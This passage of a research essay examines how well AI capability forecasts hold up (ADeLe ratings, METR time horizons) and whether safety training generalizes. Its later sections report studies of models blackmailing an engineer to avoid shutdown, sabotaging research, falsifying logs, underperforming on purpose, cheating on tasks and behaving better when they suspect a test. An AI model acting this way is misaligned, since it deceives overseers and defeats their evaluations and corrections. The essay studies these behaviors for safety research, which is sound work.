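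It may even make predictions worse, which would help explain the 0.480. When a hard benchmark is withheld, the remaining benchmarks are easier on average. A forecaster that falls back on their average will therefore overestimate success on the hard benchmark. It will underestimate success when an easy benchmark is withheld.

Much of the predictability also comes from features of the questions that have little to do with ability. A random forest that used only how unusual, long and guessable each question was had an AUROC of 0.742 on random questions. On new benchmarks, its AUROC fell to 0.644, well below the 0.747 that ADeLe achieved with all its ratings.

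ADeLe's lead over the trained Llama on new benchmarks varies by model. It is 0.086 for GPT-4o and 0.106 for Llama 3.1 405B, but only 0.006 for o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. For the other five reasoning models, the lead ranges from 0.007 to 0.044. Most leading models now reason in this way, so the average lead probably overstates how much better ADeLe would rank questions for them. ADeLe was still clearly better calibrated for o1, with an error of 0.015 against 0.095 for the trained Llama.

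*ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the research, says the method predicts how models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B will perform on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. That figure seems to be the AUROC from the random split, which was 0.882 for GPT-4o and 0.870 for Llama. AUROC isn't the percentage of correct predictions. On new benchmarks, it was lower, at 0.826 for GPT-4o and 0.818 for Llama.

### Two rivals, and a forecaster that knows only size

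Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, needs no rubrics. It works out how hard a question is from who answered it correctly. In a common version, the chance that an AI model succeeds is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ)))

where θ is the AI model's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, and α is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) extended this to several abilities, including a general one that matters for every question. They collected answers from 65 AI models to 109,564 questions and repeatedly split the models into 55 for fitting and 10 for testing. Their method predicted a test model's average score on each of 112 held-out tasks with a mean error below 7 percentage points after seeing its answers to 16 well-chosen questions,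 and below 6 points after 128. Choosing questions that used fewer tokens (word fragments) where possible reduced the text a test model had to process to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 tokens to 22,000.

"Held-out" has a narrower meaning here than in ADeLe's test. The 10 test models had not answered any questions from those tasks, but the other 55 had, and the method used their answers to estimate each question's difficulty, so it can't make predictions about a question that no AI model has tried. ADeLe can, because GPT-4o only has to read the question, but ADeLe needs thousands of answers from the AI model whose success it predicts. We can't compare the two sets of results directly, because one measures errors in a task's average score and the other how well a method ranks individual questions.

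The other rival is the structured capabilities model, proposed by Kearns (2025) in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. It is meant to address criticisms of latent factor models, which explain a large table of scores by a few hidden abilities. These abilities can change with the choice of AI models. Zhou and colleagues point out that one analysis of language models found three and another, a few months later, found one. Kearns argues that the "abilities" often mostly reflect how large each AI model is. The same goes for observational scaling laws, which compress benchmark scores into a few numbers and use them to predict other scores. In the structured capabilities model, size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores, with an allowance for measurement error. On benchmarks left out of the fit, it predicted scores more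 accurately than observational scaling laws did.

ADeLe would fail if it had learned only that larger AI models do better. It makes a separate forecast for each AI model, whose size is the same on every question, so it would give every question the same chance of success and get an AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing.

Such a forecaster could do well on the item-response test if it also had each task's difficulty. Suppose AI models' scores on a typical task have a standard deviation of 15 points, and size accounts for 80% of the variance. If the scores are normally distributed, always predicting the task's average would give a mean absolute error of about 12 points, while adjusting for size would reduce it to 15 × √0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 5.4 points. These invented figures show why an error below 7 points means little without a baseline. Krumdick and colleagues report that their method beat simple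 baselines and a version with a single ability. The comparison with the single-ability version matters more, because a single ability already captures some models' tendency to be better at everything.

Kearns's test also compares scores across AI models of different sizes, so size would help predict those scores too. The structured model beat a method whose main component largely reflects size, which is some evidence that it has learned more than size. A harder test would compare AI models of equal size, because a forecast based only on size would give them identical scores. Such a forecast could also fail across model generations. Davinci-002, an old OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, got 15.7% of ADeLe's questions right, while a Llama model with 1 billion parameters got 21.6%.

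ADeLe could predict well through a different shortcut, by learning only that some questions are harder than others. With just six of the 19 ratings, its AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.742, almost the same as with all of them. So good predictions don't show that the scales measure 18 distinct abilities. Researchers could test that by changing one demand at a time. For instance, they could make only the arithmetic in a problem harder and check whether the AI models that start to fail are those with weak quantitative reasoning.

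### Objections to the validation

The ratings come from a language model, GPT-4o, so they may be unreliable. To check them, five of the researchers rated a sample of questions themselves and discussed their disagreements. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with their conclusions averaged 0.86, slightly higher than the researchers' initial agreement with each other (0.83). The researchers were not independent, since they were applying their own rubrics, but the held-out results don't depend on their judgement because meaningless ratings would not have predicted anything on new benchmarks.

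GPT-4o was also one of the 15 AI models tested, and its successes were the easiest to predict. Its ratings might partly reflect which tasks are difficult for GPT-4o in particular. This can't explain much of the result, because ADeLe did nearly as well on Llama 3.1 405B, and ratings from another model, DeepSeek-V3, gave similarly good predictions. Ratings from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave somewhat worse predictions.

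A more serious objection is that the new tasks are still benchmark tasks. They are text questions with one correct answer, and the multiple-choice ones have at least four options. Zhou and colleagues removed 16% of the original questions because GPT-4o flagged them as ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered in the key, and later another 12% because two AI graders gave different verdicts on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. Real users ask plenty of ambiguous questions, and an agent that spends hours repairing software is doing a very different task from answering an exam question.

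Even the withheld benchmarks were not always very new to the predictive model. The 20 benchmarks come from only nine sources, and six of the benchmarks, all about time and dates, come from one collection, TimeBench. A predictive model tested on one of these six could have been trained on the other five. Withholding all the benchmarks from one source at a time would be a harder test. For AI models in use, the best test would be to record predictions about real requests before the AI model answers them.

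The AI models are also old, the newest dating from around the start of 2025. The best of them, o1, got 84% of the questions right. A model that got 98% right would leave only about 320 failures to learn from, some of them probably due to errors in the answer key. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have very few good questions at level 5 or above and will need to extend the scales. Harder questions would help ADeLe predict newer AI models, but only after those models have been built and tested, because each forest learns from the results of the AI model it predicts. Forecasting the performance of AI models that nobody has built yet, as the research group METR does with its trend in "time horizons", requires a different kind of predictive model.

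## METR's time horizons: predicting AI models that do not exist yet

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the quantity that METR's trend tracks. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need only minutes.

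### From task times to a trend

Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, and the longest take about 30 hours. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks. The researchers used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, except for 21 tasks whose length they had to estimate.

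Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and the researchers fitted this curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length for people, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls with length. σ is the same function as in ADeLe's formula, so p is 0.5 when t equals h. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those two figures imply that β is about 0.7, which puts the model's predicted chance of success at 20% on tasks of nearly four hours.

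When Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates, they found that the horizon had doubled every 212 days since 2019, or about every seven months (95% interval 171 to 249 days). The trend gives a simple forecast:

later horizon = current horizon × 2^(days between / doubling time)

The worked example starts from o1, an OpenAI model released in December 2024 with a horizon of 39 minutes, and uses a doubling time of 218 days. The target is a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, which is 257 times o1's. Reaching it takes about eight doublings, or 1,745 days, so a model should get there around September 2029. That date would be about seven months later (one doubling) if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

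The researchers first tested whether the trend held for earlier models. Their early data covered only models from 2023 and 2024, so they wrote 66 very short tasks to measure models as old as GPT-2, from 2019. They wrote these tasks without looking at how AI models did on them. The trend since 2023, fitted without the short tasks, had a doubling time of 191 days, close to the 212 days for the whole period. The test could have failed, because the 2024 models alone suggested a doubling about every three months, far too fast for the earlier years.

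### Later releases as held-out points

An AI model released after March 2025 can't have influenced the original trend line, so each release since then is a held-out point. This is called forward validation, in which the forecaster fixes the predictive model on a certain date and scores it only on later cases.

METR revised its measurements in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. The table below starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's revised horizon of 60 minutes and extends it using two doubling times from the original paper, the headline figure of 212 days and a figure of 104 days that came from the 2024 models alone. All horizons are in minutes.

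| AI model | Days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast, doubling in 212 days | Forecast, doubling in 104 days | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51 | 71 | 84 | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 87 | 80 | 107 | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 103 | 179 | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 146 | 370 | 320 (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 186 | 602 | about 720 (318–3,960) |

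All five models exceeded the forecast based on a seven-month doubling time. That forecast was too low by a factor of 2.1 on average, and it fell below METR's interval for every model except Claude Opus 4. The forecast based on a 104-day doubling time missed by a factor of 1.2, and a forecast of no change would have missed by 3.8. Even with a doubling time of 171 days, the fast end of the original interval, the forecast for Opus 4.6 is clearly too low. The faster rate fits better here than the slower one, the reverse of the backward test's result, as we would expect if growth sped up around 2024.

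The five results are not independent, because METR used the same tasks for all of them. If those tasks happened to suit recent models, they would raise every estimate.

The revised suite may also no longer be the same test. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring was faulty or models could cheat. METR believes the new suite has a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measures a slightly different quantity. The revision made progress look faster. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. Time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

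On the original tasks, METR had put GPT-5 at 138 minutes (68 to 281) and Opus 4.5 at 289 (110 to 1,268). Doubling every seven months from the old estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives forecasts of 96 and 137 minutes. Both fall inside the intervals, as do the forecasts for o3 and Opus 4. So on the original tasks, the estimates for the first four models in the table exceeded the original forecast but were consistent with it. The new suite is probably the better measure of progress, but the forecast should be scored on the old tasks because it was about them.

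Forecasters who knew about the faster rate were surprised too. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours by December.

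The forecast looked too low, but nobody could score it yet. If the time horizon was 12 hours in early February and doubled every 131 days, it would reach about 68 hours by the end of the year. If it was 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, it would reach about 30 hours, which is within Cotra's original range. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration might be real or might be a statistical artifact.

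The suite was running out of hard tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. In June 2026 METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

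METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The updated suite can test new forecasts, but because it has changed so much, it can settle old ones only if METR also runs the new models on enough of the old tasks.

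### Curves that fit the past equally well

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits four curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 results on a logarithmic scale: a straight line, a quadratic that keeps accelerating, a power law that can speed up or slow down, and a curve that levels off. They fit about equally well, but their forecasts are years apart. On average, the straight line reaches a horizon of 125 years in July 2032, and the quadratic reaches it in December 2029.

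Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to 2019 and that, with the earlier models included, the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit better. Moss added those models and found that the four curves still fitted about equally well.

A random split of the existing data can't settle this, because the curves agree there. The test has to come from a date when they disagree by more than the measurement error, and we can estimate that date from Moss's average forecasts. The straight line reaches a horizon of one month in September 2028 and takes another 46 months to reach 125 years. That is 10.6 doublings, or one every 4.4 months. The quadratic reaches the same two levels in November 2027 and December 2029. If the curves agree in December 2025, where the data end, then u months later the quadratic is ahead by approximately

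0.055u + 0.0019u² doublings

The upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times the estimate, or 1.2 doublings above it. The gap between the curves exceeds that after about 14 months, in February 2027. For Opus 4.6, the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, and the gap takes about 24 months, until December 2027, to grow that large. Each curve's forecast is also uncertain, so even then the result for a single new model could easily fail to distinguish between the curves. Results for several models would help, but less than independent measurements would, because the measurements share tasks.

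Opus 4.6 couldn't show which curve is right, because the two give similar horizons for February 2026, 5.3 and 5.7 hours. For February 2027 they are further apart, with the straight line giving about 37 hours and the quadratic about 85 (Moss's month appears to be 730 hours by the clock, not 167 working hours). But the longest tasks in the 228-task suite take about 30 hours, so testing these predictions will require longer tasks as well as newer models.

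A curve that predicts faster growth can be proved wrong much sooner. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, included a curve whose growth rate itself increases. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter pointed out that the *AI 2027* curve reached four hours by the end of that year and called the result strong evidence against it. METR's later figure for Opus 4.5, released that November, was 42 minutes, so the curve was too high by a factor of almost six. That gap was much larger than the one between Moss's curves at the time.

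Others expected growth to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. If growth dropped back to threefold, the tenfold forecast would be 2.3 times too high after about eight months. A test could therefore detect the slowdown well within a year of its start, provided METR had suitable tasks.

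Forecasts also depend on which AI models the forecaster can see. In November 2026 METR published a report on progress inside Anthropic, based partly on a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The data included three unreleased models that were better than any public one. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a steady rate with a single jump at Claude Mythos, but the internal models don't fit that pattern. Anyone who tested forecasts only on public releases would have missed this evidence.

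### Repeating the last value

The no-change baseline predicts that a score will stay at its last value. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested this baseline on 19 open AI models and 12 sets of dated questions, such as sorting patents from different years into technical categories. Each forecaster used a model's scores on questions from earlier periods to predict its score on questions from the next period. The table gives the average error in points out of 100.

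| Forecast | Next year | Next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Straight line through past scores | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Last score repeated | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Chronos-2, an AI model trained to forecast | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Over a year, repeating the last score beat the straight line and came within 0.1 points of Chronos-2, but over a month the more complex methods did better than repeating the last score. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test with new problems every month, repeating the last score had the smallest error, 8.5 points against 8.8 for Chronos-2. An error of only 2 points may therefore show very little forecasting skill.

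A forecast of no change is an easier baseline to beat for time horizons. Thomas and colleagues kept each AI model fixed and gave it newer questions, so scores could drift in either direction. METR mostly keeps the tasks fixed while the models improve, so this baseline is nearly always too low, and beating it shows only that AI models are getting better. For a curve that accelerates, a fairer baseline repeats the last growth rate, which means extending a straight line at the curve's recent slope.

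### Few tasks on public topics

The estimates depend on few tasks. In the original suite, only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that the best models' horizons passed through in 2025. That range covers two doublings, or about seven tasks per doubling, so solving one more task would raise a model's horizon by roughly 10%.

METR has also published short descriptions of most of the longer tasks. Many of these tasks are cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning jobs, which AI companies already train their models to do. A company could raise its score by paying for similar practice tasks, and it might do so without thinking about METR.

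METR keeps the contents of most tasks private, which makes it harder to memorise answers but doesn't prevent training on the same topics. Its staff also reply that the case for exponential growth rests on six years of data and on similar trends elsewhere. For example, Kwa and colleagues found an exponential trend on SWE-bench Verified, with a doubling time of about 70 days. This evidence helps answer the complaint about the small number of tasks, but it is weaker against the complaint about training, because companies also train models to repair software and some of the SWE-bench answers had leaked.

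Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. This is a good reason to reject another objection, that the fitting method automatically produces an exponential trend. A model that solves a few more tasks gets a longer horizon regardless of when it is released, but it is on trend only if it is released at the right time.

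Nguyen and Fithian question what a doubling of the time horizon means. METR had grouped its 228 tasks into 79 families of similar tasks. They fitted success curves to four-fifths of the families and tested the curves' predictions on the rest. Curves with a more flexible shape predicted the results better than METR's did. These flexible curves were almost flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, so AI models find those tasks about equally hard. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They warn that the curve could have another flat or steep stretch for tasks longer than 30 hours, which would bend the trend in time horizons even if the models' underlying ability kept growing steadily.

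The human times are uncertain as well. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them. ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the human times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to see how much this matters. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

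All of these checks use METR's own tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports results from real work. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to each month's two success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Both are far below the 12 hours METR had estimated for Opus 4.6 in February, but the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend.

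This calculation is rough because each curve has only two points, and researchers may have given the agents different work in October than in March. Still, the result fits Kwa and colleagues' warning that horizons can differ by a large constant factor between kinds of work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads OpenAI's data less favourably, finding that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Both readings can be right, because an agent can become much better at tasks it used to fail without becoming reliable at them.

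## Testing safety training on situations it did not cover

A developer can train an AI model to behave well in only a limited number of situations, and has to predict that the good behavior will carry over to the rest. If the model scores well on a safety test after training, it may have acquired the disposition the developer intended, or it may have learned what that test rewards.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites two well-known cases of programs learning the wrong thing. A game-playing program was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. A program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognize which hospital had taken the X-ray.

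A language model can learn what a test rewards in at least two ways. It can pick up a narrow habit, such as not blackmailing people in stories about office email. It can also learn to work out what its grader wants and supply that, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. These predict different behavior in unfamiliar situations:

| What the model learned | Case like the training | Unlike case that looks like a test | Unlike case that looks real |
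|---|---|---|---|
| The intended disposition | Behaves well | Behaves well | Behaves well |
| A narrow habit | Behaves well | May misbehave | May misbehave |
| Reward-seeking | Behaves well | Behaves well if it guesses what the grader wants | May misbehave |

An unfamiliar situation can therefore expose a narrow habit, but it may not expose a reward-seeking model that still thinks someone is grading it.

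### Teaching Claude Why

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from many companies sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known one, the model reads a company's email and learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behavior out. Its test averaged the rate of misbehavior over three dilemmas, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Most of the comparisons used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time. Anthropic had pretrained this model (the first stage of training, on a huge body of text) before publishing the blackmail scenario, so the model could not have read about the test during pretraining.

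They began with training cases much like the test. They generated tens of thousands of dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and trained the model on about 10,000 responses that avoided those means. Although every example showed the right behavior, the rate fell only to 15%.

Next, the researchers improved the responses by giving the model extra instructions while it wrote them, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training. The resulting responses more often explained why the unethical option was wrong, and training on the best set lowered the rate to about 3%.

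The last set, called "difficult advice", was less like the test. In it, a user faces the dilemma and asks the AI what to do. The AI has no tools and only gives advice.

| Training set | Size in tokens | Misbehavior on the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, responses that resist | about 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, responses that also give reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
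| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

On this test, the last two sets look equally good. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, a set of audits for many other kinds of misbehavior. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research, says that training on prompts very similar to the test did not improve results on these audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall result for misaligned behavior. A developer who looked only at the dilemmas would have missed this difference. Kutasov and colleagues call it risky to train on the same kind of case as the test, because doing so makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

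Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

### What made the advice work

The two kinds of training data differed in quality as well as in similarity to the test, so the results don't establish that training data should be unlike the test. Claude drafted each piece of advice, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Without this rewrite, the model trained on advice misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly better than with no extra training. Kutasov and colleagues don't describe a similar rewrite for the dilemmas.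 Some of the advice set's advantage, including its 28-fold reduction in tokens, may therefore come from better answers.

The researchers used the three dilemmas to judge many training sets, so the dilemmas also served as validation data. Luck in the selection can't plausibly explain a fall from 22% to 1%, but the selection could have favored a training set that happens to suit these three dilemmas. The audits are therefore better evidence, although they too cover a limited number of failures.

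Training data can be further from the test than advice about dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, none of them written with blackmail in mind. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. (The starting point is higher than 22% because these experiments measured blackmail alone and used a different starting model.)

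Two smaller experiments show which details of a situation can matter. Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. When the researchers added tool descriptions to ordinary chat training, the model improved faster on the dilemmas, even though the tools didn't help with the requests. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was chats without tools, so its good behavior may have depended partly on that format.

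### Good behavior that doesn't spread

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for training on stories and documents. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, a second copy on the same number about AIs that choose the wrong action, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

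The second copy is a valuable control because, if documents about good AIs work by teaching good behavior, documents about bad AIs should make behavior worse. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three copies ranked as expected, with the copy trained on bad examples last. On chat tests less similar to the documents, both treated copies behaved at least as well as the untreated copy, and the copy trained on bad examples did best on one test. On tests of agents, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

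The researchers suggest that stories about alignment may make the subject more prominent for a model, however the stories end. Kutasov and colleagues describe no such control for their own documents. They found that the benefit lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmlessness. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code, so it was a harder test of whether the effect lasts.

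Direct training in honesty can also have little effect on new cases. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested agents whose business incentives conflicted with honesty, for example when a customer was owed a refund. On held-out situations, one model's rate of deception fell from 21% to 17–18% after honesty training.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) gives the view of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models. It says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement in a research plan, with no single experiment that readers can check. But the team works with Anthropic's own models and wrote this seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, so we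 shouldn't assume that the success of the advice data is typical of safety training.

### Training against covert actions

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, ran a larger test of whether safety training carries over to situations it did not cover. They were concerned with scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues goals that its developers don't share. Scheming is hard to observe, so they measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Examples include secretly breaking a rule and underperforming on purpose.

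Researchers taught o3 and o4-mini a written set of principles against covert action and trained the models to reason about these principles before acting. They then measured covert actions on 26 evaluations that differed from the training and included more than 180 environments. In one test, Log Falsification, an agent records readings above a permitted limit and is under pressure to falsify them. In another, an agent learns that a high score on a set of questions will prevent its deployment.

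The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. We would not expect so large a fall across so many unfamiliar environments if the models had learned only a narrow habit. However, further attempts to provoke misbehavior succeeded, and the method largely, but not completely, stopped a model previously trained to pursue a hidden goal from pursuing it.

The result is much weaker evidence against reward-seeking. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test. Schoen and colleagues altered this reasoning to see whether the belief affected the models' behavior. The models took covert actions less often when they believed they were being tested and more often when they did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness of testing caused part of the improvement.

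A rough calculation shows how much awareness would have to explain. Let a be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, and suppose it never acts covertly in those runs. If c is its rate of covert action in the other runs, the overall rate is

(1 − a) × c

Before training, c must have been at least 13% for o3, since that was the average over all runs. If training left c unchanged, an overall rate of 0.4% requires 1 − a to be at most 0.004/0.13, or about 3%, so the trained model would have to suspect a test at least 97% of the time. If it suspected a test half the time, c would have fallen to 0.8%, still a large improvement.

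The calculation assumes that suspicion is no more common in the most tempting runs than in the others. If it is more common there, a lower overall share would be enough. Nobody can measure the share exactly, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down. A large real improvement is still plausible given the awareness experiments, but they make 0.4% a poor estimate of the model's rate when it sees no sign of a test.

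### Good behavior for the wrong reason

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI traced where o3's suspicion of being tested came from. The share of alignment-test runs in which the model mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during capabilities training, before any safety training. The researchers also tracked broader reasoning about how a task is graded or who might be watching, and compared a late version of the model from this stage with the released o3.

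On Log Falsification, misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to be honest for the right reasons, or it may have learned to leave its thoughts about the grader out of its written reasoning. The researchers could not yet tell which. The test in which a high score prevents deployment went the other way. Reasoning about graders rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehavior, here deliberate underperformance, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. An average over many tests can hide a failure like this one. (These figures describe o3's ordinary training, not the special training against covert actions.)

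Højmark and colleagues developed a way to distinguish honesty from reward-seeking without relying on what the model writes. They train two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learns that graders reward some feature f, such as a certain coding style, while OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. Then both do the same task, and the researchers calculate

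grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and the leadership doesn't − rate of f when the leadership wants f and the grader doesn't

The gap is zero for a model that ignores both the grader and the leadership, 100 percentage points for one that always follows the grader, and −100 for one that always follows the leadership. To check the method, the researchers measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat for rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

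They then applied the method to honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. What the model believed about the grader had little effect on whether an early version of o3 kept the promise, but a large effect on whether a late version did. Neither version had received safety training. The experiment therefore shows that capabilities training can produce a model whose honesty depends on what it believes about the grader, and that safety training has to overcome this. It doesn't show that the model trained against covert actions was reward-seeking.

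Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes models that reasoned a lot about graders but respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models even though they understated how often the models respected warnings.

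### Choosing what to hold out

Withholding a tenth of the training dilemmas at random would detect little more than memorized answers. A better split withholds whole features of a situation, chosen because good behavior might depend on them. For a model trained to give honest advice in chats, it might look like this:

| Feature | Training | Held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's role | Advises someone who faces a dilemma | Faces the dilemma and can act |
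| Setting | Short chats | Long tasks with tools |
| Kind of misbehavior | Lying to customers | Sabotage, or poor work on purpose |
| The AI's name | Its own | Another name |
| Grader | One AI judge | A different judge, with people checking a sample |
| Signs of oversight | Grading is likely | Grading seems unlikely, or would reward the wrong thing |

Changing one feature of the situation at a time shows which features the behavior depends on, while changing several together is closer to what happens in use. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) held out the judge as well as the tasks. Qwen 3 32B judged the models trained on GPT-5 mini's verdicts, and GPT-5 mini judged those trained on Qwen's, so a model could not pass by learning one judge's quirks.

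A developer that wants to predict how its next model will behave must also hold out AI models. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests predictions of which training data will make a model misbehave. It builds its predictors using 12 weaker AI models and tests them on the five strongest, with training datasets that were also held out.

Held-out cases can differ from the training cases a little or a lot. *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with the problem of recognizing forks. A familiar fork seen from a new angle is hardly a new case, and a new fork of similar design is only slightly newer. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is very different from the training examples. The essay places most AI evaluations close to the new fork of similar design.

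Researchers can measure how much test prompts differ from training prompts by checking how well a classifier can tell them apart. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a classifier did this with an AUROC between 0.964 and 0.998 on three safety benchmarks, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. When both groups of prompts came from the training data, the score was 0.503. A score near 0.5 shows that the test is too similar to the training data, but a high score doesn't show that it is different enough, because a classifier can score well using only differences in length or style.

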